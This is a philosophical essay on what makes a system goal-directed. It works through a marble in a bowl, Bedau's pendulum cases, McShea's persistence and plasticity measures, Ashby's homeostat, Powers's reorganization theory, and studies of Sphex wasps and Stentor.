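A marble flicked in a round-bottomed bowl runs up the side, rocks to and fro and comes to rest at the bottom. It does this from any side of the bowl and after any push too weak to send it over the rim. Hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal, yet in Nagel's terms it is both plastic and persistent. It is plastic because it reaches one state from many starting points, and persistent because whatever moves it away from that state also changes the forces on it so that it returns.

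The marble in the bowl closely resembles a control device. If the bowl's curve has a radius of 10 cm, the force pulling the marble back is about a tenth of its weight when it is 1 cm from the bottom, and about a fifth at 2 cm. The correction grows with the gap, as it does with a thermostat that calls for more heat the colder the room gets. In a steady draught the marble settles slightly to one side, much as the room with its patio doors open settled below 20 degrees.

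Bedau calls the marble and its bowl an equilibrium system, meaning one that tends towards a steady state. A pendulum slowing to rest is another, and so is a frictionless pendulum, whose steady state is to go on swinging. The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood also form an equilibrium system, but nearly everyone accepts that system as goal-directed, so we can't exclude the whole class. Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes the marble and the pendulum but includes the kidneys and muscles the equilibrium problem.

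The switching criterion implies that the marble has no goal, because gravity is its only means of reaching the bottom and it would never switch to another. Anyone who drops the criterion so that a thermostat with one boiler counts as having a goal needs another reason to deny that the marble has one.

### Two quick answers

One answer is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel rejected this because the description would then fit almost every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that it would misdescribe faulty systems. A thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor holds the room at 17 degrees just as persistently as a working one holds it at 20, so its goal would have to be 17 degrees and nothing would count as a malfunction.

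Another answer is that the marble has no goal because nobody cares where it stops. Bedau objects that there would then have been no goal-directed systems before there were people. There are also probably forms of life that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals even though nobody takes an interest in them. Caring isn't enough either, because a child may badly want the marble to return to the bottom of the bowl without this giving the marble a goal.

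### Nagel's extra condition

A more promising idea is that the marble is too simple to have a goal. Nagel added the condition that independent variables must govern a goal-directed system. Two variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the other at the same moment. Nagel didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several readings.

Suppose first that a system needs only two independent variables of any kind to have a goal. This excludes the marble and the simplest pendulum. But a pendulum would pass if we hung its bob from a rubber band that changes length with air temperature, because both gravity and temperature would govern the swing. It would also pass if we hung it from a balloon, because air pressure would move the balloon up and down, slightly altering the pull of gravity on the bob. Neither change gives the pendulum a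 goal. Most real pendulums would pass too, because things like air resistance affect them.

Temperature and air pressure don't bring the bob back, though, so we might require two independent restoring forces. The blood meets this requirement because the kidneys and the muscles both help return its water to the usual level. Bedau replies with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the lowest point, but adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

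We could also require the two forces to work together, which would exclude the magnetic pendulum because gravity and magnetism act independently. Unfortunately, this would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds directly to the concentration of water in the blood and neither responds directly to the other.

Nagel might instead have meant that the forces that deflect a system must be independent of the forces that restore it. The marble's aren't independent, because the distance it has moved determines how hard gravity pulls it back. But persistence consists in a restoring force that balances the deflecting one, so the two can't be independent in a persistent system while it is working properly.

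After criticism from the philosopher Woodfield, Nagel revised the condition to allow for this. The deflecting and restoring forces must be independent except for whatever balance the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms, because only the way the machine is put together links them, not a law of nature. This seems to capture something important about the engine, but Bedau points out that the same is true of the marble. Its return depends on the structure of the system as well as on gravity, since nothing brings the marble back if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides.

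The philosopher Van Gulick suggests a last requirement, that the link between deflection and restoration not be simple and direct. Bedau answers by making the pendulum increasingly elaborate. The bob ends up over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of the rubber band. The links are now remote and complicated, but the pendulum still has no goal.

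### A pendulum with a backup

The magnetic pendulum has two means of bringing the bob back, gravity and a magnet, while an ordinary pendulum has only gravity. It still has no goal, so having more than one means is not sufficient for having a goal. But it doesn't meet the switching criterion, because gravity and the magnet always pull together and it doesn't switch from one to the other.

We can build a pendulum for a spacecraft that reaches the same end state by a different means when the first one fails. While the engine fires, everything on board has weight, so the bob hangs towards the floor and a weighted lever holds a magnet out of the way. When the engine stops, the lever loses its weight and a spring pushes the magnet under the bob, where it pulls the bob towards the floor. Most people would still say that this pendulum has no more of a goal than any other. The thermostat with a second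 heater supported the same conclusion, but some people think even an ordinary thermostat has a goal, whereas an ordinary pendulum has none.

The pendulums show that the switching criterion can't solve the equilibrium problem alone. It excludes the plain marble but not the spacecraft pendulum, so a defender needs a further condition to exclude the pendulum. That condition may well exclude the marble too, in which case switching isn't needed to exclude it. A defender can avoid this difficulty by requiring the system to *find* its new means, because the spacecraft pendulum finds nothing. These cases don't show that switching is unnecessary for having a goal, since the pendulums have no goals with or without a second means.

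The system that regulates water in the blood may have a goal but no second means of reaching it, which would refute the criterion. If the kidneys stopped removing water, the muscles could respond only by releasing less of it, which is compensation rather than a second means. Nagel and Bedau both treat this system as plainly goal-directed. A defender could reply that the goal belongs to the animal, which could also drink less. That reply is reasonable, but accepting it to save the criterion means giving up a textbook example of goal-directedness in an organ system.

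### A reading that can be wrong

The marble and the thermostat also differ in a way unrelated to second means. A thermostat acts on a reading of the room's temperature, and a lamp beside the sensor can make that reading wrong. The marble doesn't depend on a reading, because its position affects it directly. If we gave the magnetic pendulum a sensor that read the bob's position and adjusted the magnet to bring the bob to a chosen spot, it would control position as a thermostat controls temperature, and people would probably disagree about it just as they disagree about thermostats.

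Requiring a sensor reading might therefore exclude the marble but not the thermostat. Bedau mentions feedback-based definitions only in a note, where he says that similar conclusions apply to them. He may be right, but none of his pendulums has a sensor, so they don't test that claim.

Okasha is more hopeful about something of this kind. He thinks that accounts based on observable behaviour have failed, partly because none has excluded the marble while also explaining how a process can have a goal that it never reaches. He suggests that all goal-directed processes might involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. In some animals, for example, the system compares this inner state with its actual state and then changes its actual state. A set point is arguably a very simple version of such an inner state. Okasha isn't sure that the idea would cover every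 case biologists care about, such as the growth of an embryo. If it doesn't, he would conclude that goal-directed processes are not a natural class, and he sketches an alternative in which we project goals onto processes that remind us of someone aiming at something.

He also observes that when an action fails, people sometimes try another means, but sometimes change their goal or give up entirely. He is arguing against behavioural accounts in general, but the point is especially awkward for the switching criterion. Its defender has to say that a person switches *as long as she still has the goal*. That is plausible, but then we have to know whether she still has the goal before we can infer anything from her failure to switch.

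### Must the goal be good for something?

Bedau thinks the repairs to Nagel's account all fail for the same reason. They concern how a system works and leave out whether the result has any value. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its steady speed, but normally nothing is better or worse off because of where a marble stops.

In his view, something can be good only for a thing that has interests. Water is good for a plant, even though the plant has no attitude towards it, because a plant can do well or badly. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

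To support this, Bedau imagines two cases in which the marble gains value without rolling any differently. In one, a creature's sense of balance depends on an organ like a marble in a bowl. In the other, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, the marble is now part of a goal-directed system. Someone might object that the complexity of the creature or the people explains the change. Bedau answers that a solar system with many planets and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal.

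The solar system is a good answer to the objection about complexity, but not to the switching criterion. A creature that lost its marble organ might steady itself by sight, and the people could buy a spirit level, but a solar system has no such alternative. Bedau's examples add a beneficiary and an ability to switch at the same time, so a defender of the criterion can say that the ability to switch makes the difference. Russell's dung beetle without front legs separates the two better. It would benefit from rolling the ball and has nothing else to push with, yet it still seems to have the goal, although a beetle can presumably vary its behaviour in other ways.

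Bedau says in a note that the value condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that it may be met even if someone merely believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. Without this allowance, a thermostat left running in an empty house would lose its goal when the family moved out. A moth circling a light bulb is harder to accommodate, because it gains nothing from the bulb, nobody intended it to circle, and it probably has no beliefs about what is good for it. Bedau could reply that steering by light usually benefits moths, much as he says the marble organ provides a sense of balance under normal conditions.

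If the value account is right, a steam engine with a governor can be goal-directed even though it has only one way of controlling its speed. The value account also gives critics of the switching criterion a way to exclude the marble. But Bedau accepts that his proposal may lose part of the appeal of Nagel's approach, which described goals without mentioning values. He also accepts that anyone who thinks people project values onto the world may have to say that people project goals onto it too.

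### Falling rocks and degrees of goal-directedness

The biologist Daniel McShea and his colleagues count some things very like the marble as goal-directed, but only to a small degree. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea 2021) presents a view called field theory, which holds that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger physical structure, or field, that guides it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound of the ship. The torpedo can be guided from anywhere the sound reaches, which makes both persistence and plasticity possible. A young sunflower has internal mechanisms that tilt it, but sunlight determines which way it turns. In a greenhouse with a fixed light, sunflowers stop turning from east to west.

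In their field theory, Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as hallmarks of goal-directedness rather than defining it by necessary and sufficient conditions. Their later chapter, *Agency as Internal Control*, calls a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, with gravity as the field. A marble in a bowl would presumably count too. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) likewise rejects the assumption that goal-directedness is all-or-none and confined to living things. But McShea and Babcock don't find persistence everywhere. A thrown ball deflected by a gust does not return to its path, whereas a bacterium swimming towards food recovers from such deviations all the time.

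This is close to the answer that Nagel rejected, but his objection is weaker if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Similarly, everything has a temperature, but it is still useful to know which things are hotter. The rock also differs from an animal in having almost no agency, which Babcock and McShea define as control that comes from structures within the thing itself. A dung beetle has one internal system for steering by light, another for getting round obstacles, and others that also add to its agency. On this view, a second means of reaching a goal would seem to give a system more agency rather than give it a goal it had lacked.

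An obvious weakness of the theory is that almost anything can be a field. Even the wall of a balloon is one for the gas inside it. A grant description published by the John Templeton Foundation acknowledges that more work is needed on what counts as a directing field and how fields direct things. The theory's account of agency also implies, strangely, that a bacterium wandering aimlessly where there is no food gradient has more agency than one climbing towards food, because nothing outside the wandering bacterium is guiding it. Babcock and McShea embrace this, though it suggests that they don't mean quite what other people do by "agency".

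### Measuring a bacterium and a fingertip

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure it. Lee and McShea define persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves a thing makes, *G* is the number that take it closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. If chance alone would make half the moves good ones, a thing that moves at random scores 0, one that always approaches the goal scores 1, and one that approaches it 52% of the time scores 0.04.

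To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path to the goal against its starting distance from the goal, and fit a line with slope *S*. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*. A thing that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. A thing whose path grows by two centimetres for each extra centimetre of starting distance scores 0.5. This measure doesn't capture whether a thing can reach the goal by different paths, which is the part of Nagel's plasticity closest to switching strategy.

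Lee and McShea first applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose towards one end. These bacteria alternate between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and they swim straight for longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position every half second. Along most of the channel, about 52% of the moves were towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of about 0.04. Plasticity was 0.714 for paths to one line across the channel and 0.502 for paths to a line nearer the source.

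They then asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger, moving one step at a time on a grid. Over 40 runs, the person first felt the warmth at an average distance of about 10 cm. Within that distance, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Further out, up to about 30 cm, it was between 0.09 and 0.26. It stayed above zero there at least partly because the person tended to move away from the edges of the plate. Plasticity was only 0.176, so the paths grew by nearly six steps for each extra step of starting distance.

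Lee and McShea warn against concluding that people are more persistent than bacteria, because the two tasks were so different. They do conclude that persistence and plasticity vary with circumstances, which suggests that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and that the two seem partly independent. Their evidence for independence is that the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse. This is a little weak, since it relies on comparing two experiments that they say are not comparable. Their thought experiment is more convincing. In it, one person zigzags towards a goal, getting very slightly closer with almost every step, while another mostly wanders at random but occasionally makes a long dash straight at it.

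If we release the marble from rest anywhere on the side of the bowl, every move until it reaches the bottom is a good one, along the shortest path. If we stop counting there, as Lee and McShea did when the finger reached the heat, the marble scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacteria and the person. We could avoid this by treating gravity as an outside force and correcting for it through *R*, as they do for the edges of the plate, but *R* would then be 1 and persistence would be undefined. So before we can calculate a score, we have to decide whether gravity guides the marble towards a goal or merely pushes it. Lee and McShea designed their method for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they say that it can't identify one, so this isn't a mistake in the method. But it means measuring goal-directedness won't settle the equilibrium problem.

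The persistence score also can't settle whether a thermostat keeps its goal when the boiler breaks down. Lee and McShea say that a thermostat makes the temperature of a house goal-directed, with changes in temperature replacing movements through space. On a winter night with no boiler, every change takes the room further from the 20-degree target. Persistence is then −1, and they treat negative scores as zero. The score describes how the room's temperature tends to change, but the lack-of-ability reply is about a goal that might survive when the system can no longer reach it.

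Lee and McShea allow that goal-directedness may have further components, and switching could be one. To measure it, an experimenter could repeatedly disable a system's usual means of reaching the goal state and record how often the system reached it another way. The spacecraft pendulum would score almost perfectly, so this measure too would be useful only for things we already had reason to call goal-directed.

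## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewires itself when it fails

A kitten's behaviour towards a fire is chaotic at first but later becomes well suited to it. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how a machine could improve in this way without anyone adjusting it. His answer was the homeostat, an electrical machine from 1948 that changes its own connections when they stop working.

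The makers of the two-stage thermostat and the spacecraft pendulum chose a backup to suit a particular fault, so a defender of the switching criterion can dismiss both by requiring a system to *find* its new means. The homeostat is harder to dismiss because Ashby did not match its settings to any fault.

### Four magnets and a stepping switch

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and it has to keep all four magnets near their central positions. Each unit produces a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre. It sends this current through coils in the other three units, which push their magnets, and it can also feed the current back to itself. Each magnet's movement therefore changes the forces on the others.

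Every input has one control for the direction of the push and another for its strength. With some settings, the magnets move to the centre and return there if someone moves them. With others, a small movement makes them swing outwards faster and faster, which Ashby calls a runaway.

The controls in each unit can be set by hand or by a stepping switch. Each switch has 25 positions, which give the inputs different values. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the switch in that unit moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving, once every two or three seconds, until the magnet comes back within the limit. The four switches together provide 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

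Ashby took the values for the settings from a published table of random numbers when he built the machine, but each switch then goes through its positions in a fixed order. Someone who knew the wiring and the positions of the magnets and switches could predict everything the machine would do next.

### A reversed connection

In one run, Ashby used only two units. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to a stepping switch. To see what happened, suppose that each magnet also tends to drift back to the centre on its own. A simplified version of the machine is then

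d*x*₁/d*t* = *bx*₂ − *x*₁

d*x*₂/d*t* = *ax*₁ − *x*₂

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the magnets' distances from the centre, *a* is the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and *b* is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. A disturbance dies away if *ab* is less than 1 and grows if *ab* is more than 1.

If *a* is −2 and *b* is 1, their product is −2, so the magnets return to the centre after a push. If the operator then reverses the hand-controlled connection, *a* becomes 2. The product also becomes 2, which causes a runaway. If magnet 1 moves right, it pushes magnet 2 right, which pushes magnet 1 further right. When magnet 1 passes 45°, its switch steps. If the next position sets *b* to 0.8, the product is 1.6 and the runaway continues. If the position after that sets *b* to −1, the product is −2 again and both magnets return.

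In the actual run, the first new position worked. Ashby tested it by pushing magnet 2. Magnet 1 had moved the same way as magnet 2 before the reversal, but now it moved the opposite way. The switch had therefore reversed one connection to make up for his reversing the other. He then reversed the hand-controlled connection again, and this time the switch had to step three times before the magnets settled.

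Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of until it was finished. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This made the machine unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he gently removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

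### Two feedback loops

Ashby calls a system like this ultrastable. Its inner feedback loop, made up of the magnets and the currents between them, compensates for pushes. Its outer loop, made up of the relays and stepping switches, changes how the inner loop responds whenever a magnet passes its limit. If the magnets rocked back and forth at 30° forever, the outer loop would do nothing.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which levels an aeroplane by moving its ailerons, the flaps that make it roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the automatic pilot will increase every roll and "persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll became large, its switches would step until they reached a setting that levelled the plane. Ashby says an ultrastable pilot could safely be connected to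 the ailerons at random, though this assumes the plane stays in the air during the search.

The homeostat drops a response that has failed and replaces it with a different one for the same goal state. I would count this as switching, though someone might call it compensation because the machine only changes the strength and direction of a current. Adjusting the strength alone would not correct the roll when the ailerons are reversed, because doing more of the same makes the roll worse and doing less only slows it, so the plane needs the opposite action.

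It is less clear whether the homeostat finds its new means or already has it built in. All its settings are on the switches from the start, so it invents nothing, unlike the woman who took the pins out of her door hinges. But nobody matched those settings to particular faults, whereas the electrician added his relay specifically for a dead boiler. Ashby could not have chosen a setting for the glass fibre, because he had not yet thought of the fibre. The homeostat has to try its settings to find one that works, much as a woman locked out of her house might try each window.

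### Powers's reorganization

William T. Powers used a similar idea in perceptual control theory, which holds that people and animals act to keep their perceptions close to internal set points. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, 1960), which he wrote with two colleagues, lists Ashby's book as its first reference. In *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (2009), an essay on how the theory developed, Powers says he modelled the theory's account of learning on Ashby's.

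Powers calls this kind of learning reorganization. When a variable that matters to an organism stays away from its set point, a reorganizing system makes random changes to the organism's control systems until the error is gone. On his theory, bad results cause behaviour to change, and the organism keeps whatever behaviour it has when they stop. Powers contrasts this with reinforcement, in which good results strengthen the behaviour that led to them.

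This works only if some random change removes the error before the organism dies. Powers admits that for about twenty years he and others had to assume it would. He found a better method in a 1980 book about how *E. coli* swims and tumbles. In his revised model, the values in a control system drift steadily in one direction while the error is shrinking, and take a new random direction when the error starts to grow. In one model with two variables, this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping at random. In another, each of 14 control systems initially affected all 14 joint angles of a simulated arm. By the end, most of the unwanted connections had disappeared and each system could control its own joint.

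Reorganization can also change goals, which complicates the switching criterion. Cziko's *Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution* describes a teenager who learned to drive in summer and skids on his first snow. He can lower the speed at which he tries to take a corner. The lower speed is a new goal, but also a new means to his larger goal of getting round the corner.

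An outer loop provides switching only if something keeps the goal state fixed while the means change. A thermostat fails this condition if its outer loop can change the set point and it has no larger goal. If the boiler is dead and the room is at 6 °C, the outer loop tries one set point after another until it reaches 6 °C, where the error disappears and the search stops. The thermostat has removed its error by abandoning its goal state. The homeostat's 45° limit keeps its goal state fixed, because the stepping switches cannot move the limit.

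### Grant the homeostat a goal, or ask for more

The homeostat does not understand magnets or currents and cannot foresee anything, but it meets the switching criterion because it switches to other means when its present ones fail. Someone who denies that a thermostat has a goal because it never switches cannot deny that the homeostat has one for the same reason. She can still deny it, because she has claimed only that switching is necessary for having a goal, but she has to say what else the homeostat lacks.

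There is some reason to credit the homeostat with a goal. Bennett argued against crediting the thermostat with one because a single short rule about its switch predicted everything that the goal was supposed to explain. An observer who knows only that the homeostat tends to return its magnets to the centre can predict that it will probably recover from a reversed connection, without knowing which settings it will end up with. Bennett could reply that "the switch steps whenever the magnet passes 45°" is also a short rule, and that it explains why the search begins and why it stops. That reply seems right to me, so the homeostat is probably only a little higher on Bennett's scale than the thermostat.

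The stepping switches could hardly be what gives the homeostat a goal, because once the magnets have settled, they would return to the centre even without the switches. Similarly, the two-stage thermostat would behave as before on most nights if the fuse in its backup blew.

### Guidance and memory

A defender could require the search to depend on how the last attempt failed. The homeostat's switch steps to the next position whether the magnet swung left or right, quickly or slowly. Powers's revised model does slightly better because it responds to whether the error is growing. People can usually do much better than either. Cziko points out that a mechanic trying to get a car to start is unlikely to change its tyre pressure.

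But Cziko also describes someone with a large set of keys who doesn't know which one opens a lock. Once he has ruled out the keys that are obviously the wrong size or shape, he can only try the rest. How one key fails doesn't help him choose the next, yet he clearly has the goal of opening the lock.

Another possible requirement is memory. If the homeostat adapts to one environment and then to a second, it has to search again when it returns to the first. Ashby contrasts this with a child, who does not forget what two times two is when she learns two times three. If the man with the keys dropped them and lost track of which ones he had tried, he would have to start again, but he would still be trying to open the lock.

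Searching without guidance or memory can be extremely slow. Ashby supposes that one setting in ten suits any given environment and that a machine takes a second, on average, to find one. If a single setting has to suit three environments, only one in a thousand will do, and the search takes about a minute and a half. If it has to suit twenty, the search takes 3.2 billion centuries. Ashby concludes that our brains do not work like this and goes on to consider systems whose parts can adapt separately. His calculation shows that the homeostat would be a very poor learner, as the lack-of-ability reply would lead us to expect. A faster search would make the machine better at reaching its goal state, but it's hard to see how speed alone could give it a goal it didn't already have.

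### Anticipation

A defender might instead require anticipation. The homeostat changes its settings only after a magnet has passed the limit. Ashby imagines adding a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the centre if the machine passes through one particular state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state. A person can often avoid such disasters by imagining the results of their actions first. Cziko's example is a host who thinks through seating plans before a dinner party and rejects those that put enemies within reach of each other.

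In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) cite Ashby's book as an example of the view that agency is robust goal-directedness or adaptive self-stabilization, which they consider too permissive. Their own theory centers on anticipation. A system is an agent only if it has an internal structure that changes how it deals with its environment in light of possible futures, and it must produce and maintain this structure itself. They have a still more demanding category, open-endedness, for systems that can create new variables, sensors or ways of acting. The homeostat isn't open-ended, because it only adjusts values within a fixed set of variables.

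However, López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation for agency, not for goal-directedness. They describe goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organization to preserve the conditions it needs to continue, and they accept that a system can do this by restoring itself after disturbances. They would probably still deny that the homeostat has a goal of its own, because Ashby chose its limits and sensors and it does not produce or repair any of its parts. A thermostat would be excluded for the same reasons, no matter how many heaters it could switch between. Their theory therefore does not support the switching criterion, even though it excludes the thermostat.

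Ashby shows that the homeostat's goal depends on choices made outside it. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps its input between 0 and 10, and a sensor turns some outside quantity *a* into an input of 5*a* − 20. The system will then keep *a* between 4 and 6. If someone changes the sensor so that the input is 5*a* + 5, the same system will keep *a* between −1 and 1. Whoever controls the sensor can therefore change the goal, much as the plumbing determined whether Dennett's simple thermostat regulated a room or a water tank.

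Simple anticipation is also easy to build. The balance-point control on a heat pump turns on the backup heat before the room gets cold, and few people would say this gives it a goal that an ordinary thermostat lacks. López-Díaz and Gershenson can exclude the control because it did not produce its own anticipatory structure, but then the criterion that excludes it is self-production rather than anticipation.

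### What happens when the search fails?

If someone wedges one of the homeostat's magnets beyond its limit, the relay stays closed and the switch steps through all 25 positions in about a minute. None of them brings the magnet back within its limit, so the switch keeps cycling until someone turns the machine off. The outer loop can respond to failure only by stepping the switch, and like a thermostat connected to a broken boiler, it repeats that response whether or not it has any effect.

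We could add a third loop that replaced the components on the switch after every complete round. But the third loop would also have only one way of responding, and so would a fourth loop added to correct the third. Any machine with a finite number of loops has an outermost one, and nothing in the machine changes that loop's strategy when it fails.

Ashby himself notes that if we count the switches among the homeostat's variables, the whole machine has a single permanent pattern of behaviour, like any ordinary stable system. It seems to change its behaviour only if we watch the magnets and ignore the switches. One of his aphorisms, in a collection published by the Cybernetics Society, is that "no system can permanently have the property that it changes properties". In his introduction to a reprint of *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962), Jeffrey Goldstein explains that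 Ashby rejected the idea that a machine could change its own organization by itself. According to passages quoted in Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties*, a machine can appear to do so only if it is coupled to another machine. In the homeostat, the stepping switches reorganize the connections between the magnets, while their own organization stays fixed.

This is a problem for the switching criterion. If every strategy needs an alternative, including the strategy for finding alternatives, then no finite system has a goal. That would exclude people as well as thermostats, unless a person has infinitely many levels of strategy. López-Díaz and Gershenson might object that living things can create new ways of acting and so have no fixed list to exhaust. But even an organism that can always create something new does so by some process, and it may have no alternative if that process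 produces nothing helpful.

A defender can avoid this result by requiring only one level of switching. On this version, a system needs more than one means to its goal, and its way of searching for a means doesn't count as one of them. This position is consistent and does not exclude people. But the homeostat then meets the requirement, and so does the two-stage thermostat unless the defender also requires a search. She also can no longer argue that the ordinary thermostat lacks a goal because it always responds to failure in the same way, since the homeostat does too at its outermost level.

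On Lee and McShea's approach, goal-directedness can come in degrees, and switching strategies after failure may only raise the degree. The homeostat would then be more goal-directed than the thermostat, but a system could have a goal without switching.

Powers describes an animal whose usual ways of getting food have stopped working. Its food-seeking systems reorganize repeatedly until it finds a way that works or starves. If reorganizing fails, all the animal can do is reorganize again, but even an animal that starves was seeking food the whole time. If it had a goal despite having no alternative to reorganizing, anyone who says a goal requires changing strategy after failure has to explain why running out of alternatives sooner would prevent a thermostat from having one.

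## The digger wasp and the single-celled Stentor

Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* stock their burrows with paralysed crickets, which their young eat after hatching. A female drags her cricket to the mouth of the burrow, leaves it there, goes down alone to inspect the burrow, then comes up and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Some wasps do this many times in a row, and writers on the mind have often used this to show that behaviour can look purposeful when it is only mechanical.

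*Stentor roeselii* is a single-celled pond organism. When something irritates it, it responds in one way after another until the irritation stops. It seems to meet the criterion of changing strategy after failure better than a hunting wasp does, although most people would be more confident that the wasp has goals.

### Forty inspections in a row

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and each time she fetched it back and went down alone. He wrote that "her persistence vanquished mine and her tactics never varied". Every other wasp he tested in that colony did the same.

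Philosophers know the story from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who retold it in a 1963 book about the brain without mentioning Fabre. Wooldridge thought a computer scientist would find the routine familiar because it resembled a set of stored subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter called Wooldridge's passage one of his favourites and coined "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. Dennett returned to the wasp repeatedly over thirty years. In 1984 he used it to describe a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously. Many others repeated the story as established fact, and Keijzer quotes one who claimed that the trick would work on all *Sphex* wasps.

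As with the thermostat, one could argue that the wasp was never acting for a purpose, because she would never try anything else. But some of the philosophers Keijzer quotes draw a weaker conclusion. Peter Carruthers writes that the wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal of the sequence, and Ruth Millikan writes that she seems not to understand the purpose of what she is doing. A wasp could lack that understanding and still have the goal, as someone giving the lack-of-ability reply would say of her.

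### Wasps that broke the routine

Fabre's own results were mixed. In a second colony, the wasps repeated the visit two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. The next day he tried a third site, where the wasps kept repeating the visit. He concluded that colonies like the second were a minority, though Keijzer notes that Fabre gave no reason for thinking so.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on a related wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, she went down alone four times and took the grasshopper in the fifth time. The next day, she took it in after they had moved it four times, and on the last day she ran inside seven times before she stopped going in without it. Wooldridge left out this result, though Keijzer found it in the popular science book that was probably Wooldridge's source, in the same paragraph as Fabre's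 wasp.

Later biologists got a similar spread of results. Gerard Baerends, studying a wasp that hunts caterpillars, got it to repeat the visit up to twenty times before it skipped the visit and pulled the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner got no more than three or four repetitions from another species of the same genus. The most systematic test in Keijzer's survey is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps, placing the prey in random order at 15 positions between 2 and 8 cm from each burrow's entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five broke the routine.

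Keijzer is right that the wasps don't usually repeat the visit endlessly, but Brockmann's wasps were not very flexible either. Slightly more of them kept repeating the visit until the trials ended than changed their approach. Since she stopped after fifteen trials, we don't know how many of the twelve that kept repeating it would have changed on the sixteenth or the fiftieth.

The repeated visit can be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round, going in head first and coming out head first, ready to seize the prey. Such a wasp has to learn to turn at the entrance before it can skip the visit. Brockmann thought the visit helped because prey can easily get stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards, and Keijzer adds that the wasp may be checking for parasites.

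A wasp whose prey has gone looks for it, finds it in a new place each time and carries it back, so this isn't quite blind repetition either. She is persistent and plastic in Nagel's senses, but she doesn't skip the visit. When Brockmann finally put the prey where the wasp herself had left it, the wasp always drew it in. Repeating the routine would therefore have worked as soon as the experimenter stopped interfering. In this respect, the wasp is less like a thermostat with a dead boiler than like someone who keeps redialling an engaged number, which is often sensible.

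Wasps sometimes face a similar problem outside the laboratory. On sandy slopes a caterpillar may slide away from the burrow while the wasp is turning round. Keijzer describes one of Teschner's wasps that lost her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it above the opening, held it back with her legs as she turned, and got it in. If she had never done this before, she found a new means after the old one failed, which the homeostat cannot do.

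Baerends also found that his wasps adjust how much food they bring. Each female looks after several nests at different stages and visits each one without prey before bringing more. Baerends used artificial nests to change the contents, and what a wasp found on such a visit affected how many caterpillars she brought that day and even the next. So a wasp can follow a rigid routine for getting a caterpillar into the nest and still adjust how many she fetches.

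### One cell, five responses

*Stentor roeselii* is trumpet-shaped and just visible to the naked eye. It attaches its foot to a water plant or debris, builds a tube of mucus around its lower half, and feeds by beating the tiny hairs (cilia) around its mouth to draw in water. The American biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described its behaviour in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906). In his best-known experiment, he used a fine pipette to add a cloud of carmine, a red powder, to the water flowing towards the cell's mouth.

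At first the cell carried on as normal and swallowed some of the grains. Then it bent to one side, often several times. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia and drove the water away. If that failed too, it contracted into its tube, where it was safe from the grains but could not feed. After about half a minute it stretched out again.

Jennings found it especially interesting that the cell next contracted at once, even though the grains were still arriving exactly as they had at the start. If it responded only to its surroundings, it should have ignored the grains, as it had at first. It might keep contracting for ten or fifteen minutes, staying in the tube a little longer each time. Finally it contracted so violently inside the tube that its foot came loose, and it swam away to build a new tube elsewhere.

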